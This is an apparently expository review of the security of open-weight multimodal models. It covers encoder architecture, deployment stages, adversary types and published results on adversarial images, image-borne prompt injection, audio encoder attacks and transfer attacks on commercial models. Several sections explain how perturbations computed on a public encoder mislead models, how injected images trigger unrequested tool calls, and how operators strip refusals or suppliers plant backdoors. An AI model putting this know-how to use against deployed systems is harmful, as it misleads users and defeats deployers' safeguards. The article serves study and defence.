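# Security of open-weight multimodal models in deployment, and safeguards at the embedding level

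## How open-weight multimodal models are built and deployed

An open-weight multimodal model accepts images, audio or video as well as text, and anyone can download its trained parameters. People and organisations run such models on hardware they control, for instance to read scanned documents or search picture archives. These systems raise distinct security questions because an attacker can have an exact copy of a victim's model, or of the part that processes images. Anyone can also alter a copy and distribute it. One family of defences acts on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts an image before it produces any text.

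### Open weights, open source and access

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a current system has billions of them. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes those numbers, whether or not it also publishes the code or training data. The meaning of "open source" is less settled. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* applies the term to models with public source code, while *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes a lack of consensus on its meaning and treats weights, code and training data as separate components. Inkling, a large model from Thinking Machines Lab, shows why this separation is useful. Its weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the training data only as public, acquired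 from third parties, or synthetic, so a company that adopts Inkling can inspect every parameter without knowing what data the model was trained on.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A model can be free to use and still be closed. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes increasing levels of access, from an API for ordinary use, to an API through which customers can retrain a hosted model, to public weights. At the first two levels, the provider can monitor use and revoke access, but nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded. Anthropic could ban accounts that misused its closed Claude models, as CBS News reports, because every request passed through its systems.

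A model can be offered at two levels of access at once, or move from one level to the next. Inkling is available both by API and by download. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3 through a website and an API, and in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the full weights on 27 July 2026. In security terms, K3 was a closed model until its weights were released.

### From pixels to an answer

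Most multimodal models process an image with three components in sequence. The first is the vision encoder, which *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models*, a December 2025 survey by Xiao, defines as the neural network that turns pixels into the numerical vectors a language model takes as input. A projector then converts these vectors to the language model's format, and the language model generates the text.

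*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which documents a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity work, gives the size of the data at each step. The image enters as 384 by 384 pixels with three colour values each, or 442,368 numbers. The encoder is SigLIP, a public model from Google. It divides the image into a 27 by 27 grid of squares called patches and produces an embedding of 1,152 numbers for each of the 729 patches. Its many layers pass information between patches, so each embedding depends on the whole picture, and a change in one corner can alter all of them. The projector maps each embedding from 1,152 numbers to 4,096 and then down to 2,048, the length that this language model uses for a token, its unit of text (a word or a piece of one). The software inserts the 729 results into the slots reserved for the image in the user's question. The language model then processes one sequence in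 which picture and words have the same form. It scores each of 32,768 possible next tokens, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

The encoder E turns the image X into embeddings Z = E(X). The projector P transforms these embeddings, and the language model g uses the result and the text T to produce the answer Y = g(P(Z), T). *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the same three operations in general terms as encoding, fusion and output generation.

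Embeddings are useful because distance between them tracks likeness of content. Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per image, and a photograph of a cat had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose further that a matching text encoder placed the caption "a cat" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the caption "a truck" at (0, 0.6, 0.8). To get the distance from photograph to caption, subtract number by number, square the differences, add them and take the root:

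- to "a cat": √(0.2² + (−0.2)² + 0²) = √0.08 ≈ 0.28
- to "a truck": √(0.8² + 0² + (−0.8)²) = √1.28 ≈ 1.13

The photograph's embedding is four times closer to the correct caption, "a cat", than to "a truck". If someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to move the embedding to (0, 0.8, 0.6), the distance to "a truck" falls to 0.28 and the distance to "a cat" grows to 0.85. A person still sees a cat, but every later component works from an embedding that matches "a truck".

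Training puts the embeddings where they are. OpenAI's CLIP, the model that established the method in 2021, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, as Xiao recounts. For an image embedding x and a batch of caption embeddings y₁ to yₙ, the training procedure computes the probability of caption i as

e^(τ x·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(τ x·yⱼ)

where x·y is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and τ is a learned constant that sharpens the contrast. It then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the true caption, and does the same in the other direction, from caption to image. In the toy example x·y is 0.96 for "a cat" and 0.36 for "a truck"; with τ at 10, the cat caption gets a probability of 99.8 percent. SigLIP replaces the competition within a batch by a separate yes-or-no judgement on each pair.

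CLIP's training compares one summary embedding per image with one embedding per caption, but the language model in a system like VectraYX receives the embeddings of all the image's patches. A safeguard that inspects only the summary embedding therefore does not inspect the embeddings the language model receives.

### Current models and the encoders they share

The following open-weight models, all from the summer of 2026, accept images.

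| Model | Weights released | Inputs besides text | How an image enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (Google) | 3 June 2026 | images, audio | one matrix multiplication, no encoder |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | 15 July 2026 | images, audio | a short stack of simple layers |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | images, video | its own encoder, 401 million parameters |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines Lab) | 30 July 2026 | images, audio | as in Inkling |

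The date for Gemma comes from van Weelie's *Google releases Gemma 4* (2026), the date for K3 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the date for the smaller Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

For several years, most open-weight multimodal models processed images with CLIP or the related encoder SigLIP. *OpenVision* (2025) described recent multimodal models as relying "almost exclusively" on CLIP. Xiao lists 64 vision-language models from 2023 to 2025, and a count of that list shows that 29 use CLIP or SigLIP alone or nearly so. Three more combine one or both with other encoders, which brings the share to half. This share is an underestimate because Xiao classes the encoder in Moonshot's older Kimi-VL as custom, although it started from SigLIP's weights, according to *MoonViT-V2*, a third-party model card on Hugging Face.

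The 2026 releases in the table depart from this pattern. The same card describes K3's encoder as trained from scratch, as does arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, though both accounts are second-hand. Inkling has no separate pretrained encoder, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). Other models still share encoders. VectraYX uses SigLIP off the shelf. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that Google's model for producing search embeddings reuses Gemma 4's vision encoder, and that training the encoder further greatly improved results on multimodal tasks. Developers of multimodal language models often skip this further training and keep the encoder frozen, meaning its weights don't change. An attacker who downloads the public original of a frozen encoder therefore has the same component that the product runs.

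An encoder built in-house for an open-weight model is as public as CLIP, since it ships with the other weights. But using one limits how many other products a single adversarial image or backdoor might affect.

Most people cannot afford to run Kimi K3, but they can also study its vision encoder separately, without expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues stress that releasing a large model does not make it usable, because the hardware it needs is expensive. Inkling, for example, needs 2 terabytes of graphics memory at full precision. K3's vision encoder is much smaller. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists it at 401 million of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or about one seven-thousandth. At two bytes per parameter, the encoder fits in 0.8 gigabytes.

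Some safeguards harden or inspect the output of a vision encoder, and it is not obvious where to apply them in a model that has no encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single multiplication that uses 35 million parameters. The embeddings that enter the language model are then little more than rearranged pixels, so the language model itself has to recognise what an image shows.

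### The deployment pipeline

A published model file has no effect until a chain of software runs it. The deployer is the party that runs this software, for itself or for others. Hugging Face's guide to Inkling gives an example of a request that includes a photograph of a food supplement and asks whether its components interact. Such a request depends on seven stages.

1. Download. The deployer picks a model and fetches its weights, its configuration files and sometimes program code that comes with them. The deployer may also fetch an altered version, such as one that a third party has retrained or compressed.
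2. Loading. Serving software reads the files into memory and, if the deployer allows it, runs the accompanying code.
3. Preparation of the input. The software fetches the photograph, decodes and resizes it, and converts the question to tokens. A filter on incoming material works here.
4. Encoding. The encoder and projector turn the image into embeddings. A search system may stop at this point and store an embedding in an index.
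5. Generation. The language model produces text from the combined sequence.
6. Checking. A filter or a second model examines the text before anyone receives it.
7. Action. A person reads the answer, or software executes what the text requests, for example a database query or an e-mail. Such external functions are the model's tools.

The person deploying a model may not see these stages as separate. In Hugging Face's example for the serving program vLLM, one command downloads Inkling's weights, loads them across several graphics processors and starts a server. The command also allows code from the model's repository to run and lets the model's output determine when tools are called. This is convenient, but it removes the pause in which someone might have checked the files. The command includes no filter for stages 3 or 6. Thinking Machines Lab recommends that deployers add input and output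 classifiers themselves, so following the quick instructions normally produces a deployment without them.

### Three adversaries

People who discuss whether open models are "safe" often have different attackers in mind. Three kinds of attacker matter here, and each controls a different part of the pipeline.

The outsider controls an input to a system that somebody else runs. They submit a hostile image directly, or leave it on a web page or in an e-mail that the system will read. The deployer is honest, the model file is intact, and stages 1 to 7 run as designed.

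The tampering supplier controls the model before the deployer gets it. It may insert either malicious code that runs at stage 2 or a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when an image or text contains a chosen trigger. Because developers reuse encoders, a supplier can tamper with the encoder alone and affect the products built on it. Jain and colleagues include this case in their survey.

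A malicious operator downloads the model and runs it on private hardware to get harmful output. The deployer is also the adversary, so this person controls the whole deployment and has no victim system to break into.

An attacker's options depend on how much they know about the target. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, and can compute how strongly a small change to each pixel would move the output towards or away from their goal. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, so they must either learn from many queries or prepare the image on another model, called a surrogate, and hope the attack transfers. A private product with a public encoder falls between the two, because the attacker has all of E but can only study P and g from outside. Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 36 assume black-box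 access, 16 white-box, 4 something in between and 9 a mixture. Of the 65, 58 involve images or video. These counts cover peer-reviewed research, so they reflect what academics find worth studying and don't measure how often such attacks occur in practice.

The attacker adds a small change δ to the image X and submits X + δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the change to any single pixel value, so with ε at 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the δ within this budget that moves the model's answer furthest from the correct one, and in a targeted attack, for the δ that brings it closest to an answer the attacker chose. An attacker who has only the encoder can pursue the same two aims by pushing the embedding E(X + δ) away from E(X) or towards the embedding of another image, which researchers have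 done successfully.

### Prompt injection through an image

An outsider who wants more than a wrong description may try prompt injection. This means placing an instruction in material that the model should only process, so that the model follows it as though the user or deployer had given it. In an image, the instruction can be legible text or a pixel pattern that looks like nothing in particular but whose embeddings have the effect of an instruction.

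This is possible because, in the design described earlier, the picture and the user's words sit in one sequence in the same numerical form after stage 4. Nothing in that form reliably marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to examine. A filter that checks only the typed text misses an instruction written in the picture. When asked about an infographic in an informal test by Hugging Face, Inkling first transcribed the text in the image and then reasoned from the transcript. Transcribing helps with documents, but it also puts any sentence in the picture into the model's working text as ordinary words, which is a further reason for caution about legible writing in images.

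The harm depends on stage 7. An injected instruction can mislead a person who reads the answer, or trigger actions if software executes the model's tool calls. In 2023 work by Fu and colleagues, cited by Jain and colleagues, altered images made a model call tools, such as those for managing a calendar, that the user had not requested in their harmless question. The user is the victim in such a case, and the outsider needs no account on the system.

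Prompt injection has a different aim from a jailbreak, which tries to make the model produce content its developer has forbidden. One image can do both.

### Which safeguard addresses whom

A safeguard constrains an adversary only if the adversary cannot switch it off. What each kind of safeguard can do therefore depends mostly on the control each of the three has over the pipeline.

| Safeguard | Stage | Outsider | Tampering supplier | Malicious operator |
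|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the source of files, loading them without running their code | 1, 2 | no | yes against altered files and hidden code; no if the original trainer planted a backdoor | no |
| Encoder trained to resist altered images | 4 | partly | no | no |
| Detector that reads embeddings | 4 | partly | sometimes, if trigger images stand out | no |
| Filters on inputs and answers | 3, 6 | partly | sometimes, if the planted behaviour shows | no |
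| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | 5 | partly | no | weakly, since the operator can remove it |
| Limits on tools, human approval of actions | 7 | limits the damage | limits the damage | no |
| Withholding the weights, or dangerous material from the training data | before 1 | denies white-box access, if the weights stay private | no | yes, but only before release |

The last column is nearly empty because the malicious operator runs every stage and can delete any component that an honest deployer would add. Thinking Machines Lab does not count refusals in its own models as a durable safeguard, because users can retrain open weights. Solaiman and colleagues observe that monitoring also fails when models run on local hardware. The remaining safeguard is the choice of what to train and what to publish. Embedding-level safeguards, which occupy stage 4, defend against outsiders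 and in some cases against tampering, but not against misuse by the person who holds the weights.

A malicious operator who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with such a model "those safeguards are gone". This does not apply to a hospital that runs the same model behind its own filters. A stranger who uploads a hostile scan can study the model at home but cannot remove a filter from the hospital's server. Knowing the weights may well be enough to defeat a particular filter, but this has to be tested.

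A person with the same intention can be a different type of adversary depending on what they do with the model. Someone who types requests for weapon designs into another party's chatbot is an outsider, because the deployer's checks still apply. If they download the model and remove its refusals, they become a malicious operator. If they then upload the modified model under a reassuring name, they are also a tampering supplier to anyone who downloads it.

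## Attacks computed on a public image encoder

An outsider who wants a multimodal model to misread a picture does not need the whole model. A copy of the vision encoder may be enough. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Anyone can download the encoder that the product runs.
2. The encoder's weights show which pixel changes move the embedding most.
3. The language model receives nothing of the picture except its embedding.

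A picture can look like one thing to a person while the model responds as if it showed something else. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) showed that access to a public encoder alone was enough to undermine refusals in models built on it.

### What the argument needs

Products that keep CLIP or SigLIP frozen use a public encoder. If a developer trains the encoder further and keeps the new weights private, the attacker has access only to a related encoder, and an attack computed on it has to transfer to the private one.

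The claim about the language model follows from the formula Y = g(P(E(X)), T), in which the picture X appears only inside E. If an attacker found a change δ for which E(X + δ) equalled the embedding of another picture X′, the model would respond to X + δ and X′ in the same way for any question T, because g would receive the same input. A larger language model or better refusal training would not change this.

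In practice, an attacker cannot match a target embedding exactly. VectraYX's encoder, for example, turns 442,368 pixel values into 839,808 numbers, so the attacker has fewer values to adjust than numbers to match, and can change each value only within the budget ε. A targeted attack can therefore only bring the embedding near the desired one, and the projector and language model determine whether it is close enough for the attack to work. An untargeted attack is easier because it only has to move the embedding out of the region that produces a correct description, and almost any direction will do that.

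In addition to the three premises, the attack requires that changes a person would overlook move the embedding far enough to alter the answer. Only experiments can determine whether they do, though simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible.

### Why the weights matter

A hypothetical encoder, far simpler than any real one, multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.05.

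An attacker who knows the weights raises every value that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers every value that has a negative one by 0.05. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the output, so the total is

150,528 × 0.0005 ≈ 75.

An attacker without the weights has to guess the signs. About half of the changes then push the output up and half push it down, and they nearly cancel. What remains is typically

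√150,528 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.19.

Both attackers changed every pixel value by the same amount, but the informed attacker moved the output 388 times as far as the random one. If the signs of the weights follow no pattern, ordinary pictures give outputs within a few units of zero. A shift of 75 puts the output far outside that range, while a shift of 0.19 is small compared with the normal variation between pictures. The gap widens with resolution because the informed attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while the random attacker's grows only with the square root of that number.

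Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation of adversarial images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It is better at explaining why the weights are valuable to an attacker than at describing real networks. A real encoder has many layers, so no single list of weights gives the right sign for each pixel. The attacker has to get the signs from the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if each pixel value rose slightly and is computed with the same procedure that developers use in training. The gradient is accurate only close to the current image. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), networks are also unusually non-linear in the directions that adversarial changes take, which contradicts the assumption behind the simple sum. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

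*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that adversarial perturbations clearly shift CLIP's embeddings, even at small perturbation budgets. This shift may or may not change what a complete model writes.

### A test on four open models

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a paper from the French defence company Thales, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested this on four open-weight models. They drew 1,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and paired each with another random picture as the target. The targeted attack changed the first picture to reduce the mean squared difference between its embedding and the target's. The untargeted attack changed it to increase the difference from its own original embedding. Both attacks computed gradients through the encoder only. Each model then described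 the altered picture in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether the attack had worked.

| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
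| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The figures are means over four runs. In one of the paper's examples, Granite-Vision described an altered photograph of a military tank as an ambulance. Random pairing makes the targeted test hard because the original and the target may be unrelated, such as a dog in a meadow and a bedside lamp. An attacker who can choose an easier target, such as one vehicle in place of another, might succeed more often than these rates suggest.

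The encoder's share of the parameters affects how much computation an attack needs but has little bearing on how vulnerable the model is. FastVLM has the smallest encoder in the table, and the untargeted attack worked on it almost every time. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor, whereas an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Attacking through the encoder also reduced memory use on the two models that Zini and colleagues measured, from 44–47 percent of the processor's 80 gigabytes to 13–16 percent. The calculation doesn't involve the language model, so a larger one does not increase the computation needed, even in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, where the encoder is only 0.9 percent of the model.

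All four models are small and older than the releases of summer 2026. Kimi K3 keeps a separate encoder, so attacking the encoder alone would take far less computation than attacking the whole model, though the success rates may differ. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder, so an image that matched the embedding of a target picture would be nearly a copy of it, and a person would notice. An attacker would have to compute the attack through the language model instead.

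Zini and colleagues also tested each altered picture on the model whose encoder they had used to make it. They argue that the picture would work against any system with the same encoder. This is reasonable if the weights and image preprocessing are identical, but they did not test it on a second product.

### Why one model resisted

Phi-3.5-Vision's descriptions were wrong in at least 93 percent of untargeted attempts, so the computed changes did reach the embeddings that its language model uses. Targeted attempts still failed, even with four times the budget, though the same increase nearly tripled the success rate of targeted attempts on Qwen2.5-VL.

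Zini and colleagues call the model an outlier and identify no specific cause. Its encoder may be harder to steer towards a chosen point, or the attack may have matched the target at a different layer from the one the projector uses. The team had to adapt its method to each model because some expose intermediate layers and others only final embeddings, and a picture that matches the target at one layer may not match it at another. Such a mismatch would weaken targeted attacks much more than untargeted ones. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring how close the altered picture came to the target at the language model's input, and the paper does not report those distances.

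In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried a different attack on four open models and found similar resistance in one of them, BLIP-2. Its answers were unchanged in all 2,205 comparisons, even when they had used BLIP-2 itself to prepare the attack. They suggest several possible causes, including the shrinking of the picture from 448 to 224 pixels a side and the narrow component between encoder and language model, but don't claim that any of these is the explanation. A deployer who chose Phi-3.5 or BLIP-2 for safety on this evidence would be relying on resistance that nobody has explained and that an adaptive attack might remove.

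### What a language model acting as judge can miss

The Thales experiments used Granite-4.0-micro, a small language model, to judge whether two one-sentence descriptions shared a main idea, object or action. In the untargeted test, the attack counted as successful if Granite labelled the descriptions "different". But two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can also differ in this way, for example if one mentions the dog and the other the man throwing a ball. Zini and colleagues do not report how often Granite found a difference between two descriptions of an unaltered picture, or between descriptions made before and after adding random noise of the same size as the attack. Without those figures, we cannot tell how much of the 93 to 99.8 percent success rate is due to the attack.

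The targeted rates are more reliable. An accidental success requires the judge to match descriptions of two unrelated pictures, which will happen occasionally because some random pairs show the same thing, such as a dog. Phi-3.5's rate of about 2 percent already includes these accidents, so it is a rough upper limit on how often they occur. Almost all of Granite-Vision's 41 percent is therefore a real effect, while Phi-3.5's 2 percent may include no real successes.

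Other language-model judges have done badly under comparable conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges of harmful content with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance on answers from models under attack. An automated judge had flagged all 6,642 answers as harmful, but the human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases. Judging harm is harder than judging whether two captions match, so the error rate doesn't apply to Granite. But the errors tended to inflate the attacker's success, and a lenient judge of captions would do the same.

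A changed answer also doesn't show what the attacker gained. Liu and Lao compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to the altered picture, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. They scored separately whether the answer changed and whether the attackers' chosen content appeared in it. The answer changed in 66.4 percent of pairs, and nearly all the unchanged pairs came from BLIP-2. Content resembling what the attackers had chosen appeared in 50 pairs, or 0.756 percent, and the exact phrase appeared in two. The successes clustered on screenshots and documents, where a web address or an account number is plausible. The attack had to deliver a particular phrase through a general-purpose noise pattern, which is harder than matching one picture's embedding to another's. Still, the gap shows that a high rate of changed answers implies little about whether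 an attacker can control what the model outputs.

### Whether people notice the changes

Zini and colleagues describe the changes at ε = 0.05, their smallest budget, as hardly visible, but they did not test this on people. This budget lets each pixel value change by up to 12.75 on a scale of 0 to 255. At their largest budget, 0.20, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 77 to 179, and few people would miss that across a whole picture. The results at 0.05 are therefore the ones relevant to hidden attacks.

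Even these may be visible to someone looking for them. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been changed in this way. They recognised most altered pictures at a budget of 4/255 and over 80 percent at 8/255, well below 12.75/255. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), an attack with a budget of 16/255 on a network built to resist such changes erased the kerbs in a photograph of a bobsled and left faint shapes on the white background.

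The more recent *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower detection rates. Viewers identified 42 percent of altered pictures at 16/255 and 27.4 percent at 8/255, although they knew that some pictures had been altered. The attack method seems to affect visibility as much as the perturbation budget does. When ten participants had to pick the 20 most altered of 40 pictures, all at 16/255, they chose 84 percent of those from one method and about 30 percent of those from another. Nobody has run such a test on pictures from the Thales attack, so its visibility is unknown.

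Invisibility helps an attacker when an honest user has to handle the picture, but it helps little when software collects pictures and no person looks at them.

### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used questions with known answers, so it needed no judge model. It compared LLaVA-1.5-13B, which joins a frozen CLIP encoder to its language model through a simple projector, with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which feeds image embeddings into extra layers placed throughout the language model. The untargeted attack used gradients through the entire model, so it assumes access to more than the encoder. The table gives the percentage of 500 questions answered correctly and, in brackets, the share of originally correct answers lost.

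| ε | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 (8%) | 36.2 (15%) |
| 8/255 | 79.0 (10%) | 33.0 (23%) |
| 16/255 | 76.8 (12%) | 36.2 (15%) |
| 128/255 | 67.4 (23%) | 37.4 (13%) |
| 255/255 | 51.4 (41%) | 31.4 (25%) |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more robust of the two, because it lost fewer percentage points, particularly at high budgets. That conclusion is shaky. Llama began with 42.8 percent, far below the 75.2 percent that Meta reports, and Fox and colleagues attribute this mainly to their own set-up, for instance the format of the prompts. A model with fewer correct answers has fewer to lose. As a share of those answers, Llama lost more than LLaVA at each of the three small budgets in the table, which are the only ones relevant to a hidden change. (The last row for Llama starts from 41.6 percent, because the team had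 to repeat that run.)

Llama's losses also rise and fall as the budget grows. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so an attack that always found the worst change would never get weaker as the budget grew. The margin of error, which is 3 to 4 points with 500 questions, may explain part of the pattern, and weak optimisation may explain the rest.

The two studies measured different things, so these losses may not be as mild as they look beside success rates above 93 percent. A caption fails if its main subject is wrong, whereas a model can guess the answers to many questions about a picture. At 255/255 the attacker may replace the picture completely, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4 percent. Either about half of its score did not depend on the picture, or the attack fell far short of the worst case. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it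 contained an accepted answer or formed part of one. Read literally, that rule accepts "unknown" where people had answered "no". The drops therefore probably understate what a determined attacker could do, and the caption test probably overstates it.

### Shared speech encoders

The same argument applies to sound, where the best evidence is in some ways cleaner than the evidence for images because it includes a random-noise control. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, studied Qwen2-Audio, an open-weight model that uses the public speech encoder Whisper. Using only the encoder's gradients, they computed one quiet noise pattern for each of three target phrases, such as "unlock the door", and added it to recordings not used in the calculation. An attack succeeded only if the model's transcription matched the phrase, with some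 allowance for spelling in one case. Average success across three collections of recordings ranged from 72.8 to 92.6 percent, depending on the phrase. Random noise with the same perturbation budget never succeeded, a contrast that the toy encoder predicts and that the image experiments did not test.

Ziv and colleagues tested only one model, so the danger to other products built on Whisper is still an inference. Ordinary processing may also destroy the noise before it reaches the encoder. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested a different attack and found that a compression codec stopped nearly all attempts. However, the noise in that attack survived changes of scale, and it failed under shifts in time only when it had not been designed to withstand them. An attacker who knows which codec a product uses may be able to design noise that withstands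 the codec too.

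## Transfer of image attacks to closed models

An outsider who wants to attack a closed model can compute an adversarial image on public surrogate models. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than those used to compute it.

Experiments from 2026 strongly support the claim that altering a picture can make a closed model misdescribe it, for example by reporting a fire hydrant in a photograph of a dog. People often confuse this with the claim that a single picture can make many different models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. A large study from 2024 found almost no transfer of this second kind.

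### Misdescriptions by commercial models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five public encoders as surrogates, three of them versions of CLIP. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with a random target photograph from another collection, then altered the original, within a budget of 16/255, to bring its embeddings on the surrogates close to the target's. In August 2026 they sent the altered photographs to five commercial models and asked for descriptions of at most 25 words. An attack succeeded if the model's description of the altered photograph closely matched its description of the target. The last column gives the better result of two earlier attacks on the same photographs.

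| Model | Success | Better of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 81.2% | 71.3% |
| Mean | 66.7% | 45.4% |

With 1,000 pictures per model, the margin of error is about 3 points. On the same pairs, the attack averaged 75.0 percent on six older commercial models and 86.3 percent on six open-weight ones.

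Newer models were not always more resistant. Attacks succeeded less often against the GPT-5.6 models than against GPT-5.5 (69.6 percent), and less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8 (82.2 percent), but slightly more often against Gemini 3.7 Flash than against Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6 percent). Measured resistance also depends on the attack. GPT-5.6 Luna looked fairly robust when attacks succeeded 25.0 percent of the time, but a better attack more than doubled that rate.

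A second team, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), got similar results in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used three CLIP surrogates and the same budget, and their own attack succeeded on 44.5 to 76.8 percent of pictures across six commercial models. Both teams also ran the same three earlier attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each attack and model, their success rates differ by at most 2.3 percentage points, although they used different sets of surrogates. The rates are therefore unlikely to be the product of one laboratory's set-up.

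Letting the models reason before answering barely changed the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack, which went from 44.5 to 46.1 percent on GPT-5.4, from 76.8 to 74.0 percent on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8 to 51.0 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. This is to be expected if these closed models are built like the open ones, because their reasoning would start from the altered embeddings.

### How much depends on the threshold

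These figures come from an automated judge. The model under attack describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5 as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and papers from other groups use much the same procedure, so the choice of threshold affects results across this line of work.

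The judge's instructions assign a score of 0.5 to 0.7 to two descriptions that have the same subject but differ in perspective or lack details, and 0.3 to 0.5 to two that share only a general theme. A score of exactly 0.5 fits both bands. Jia and colleagues count 0.5 as a successful attack, whereas Yuan and colleagues require a higher score. If the target shows a man flying a red kite on a beach, "a person with a kite in a park" could score 0.5 and pass Jia and colleagues' threshold, although it gets the place wrong and leaves out the colour.

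Yuan and colleagues scored the same set of pictures at four thresholds:

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
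| Mean | 85.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% | 6.8% |

The attack appears to succeed almost always in the first column and almost never in the last. The last column probably understates its success, because even two accurate descriptions of the same photograph may not reach 0.9. Interpreting that column requires knowing how often a model's descriptions of the same unaltered picture reach 0.9.

Yuan and colleagues tried four older attacks on 100 pairs. These attacks barely work, and their few successes could be accidents, so their success rates provide a check on how often accidental matches occur at the lower thresholds. On the six commercial models, none of the four attacks scored above 1 percent at a threshold of 0.5 or above 9 percent at 0.3. Accidental matches therefore explain almost none of the rates at 0.5. Zini and colleagues did not include such a check in their untargeted tests.

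The check gives a different result for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. The same four attacks scored 9 to 16 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 54 to 68 percent at 0.3. Yuan and colleagues' own attack reached 28.0 and 77.3 percent, so most of its apparent success at the lower threshold may be accidental. Vague descriptions would have this effect because they can resemble each other whatever the pictures show.

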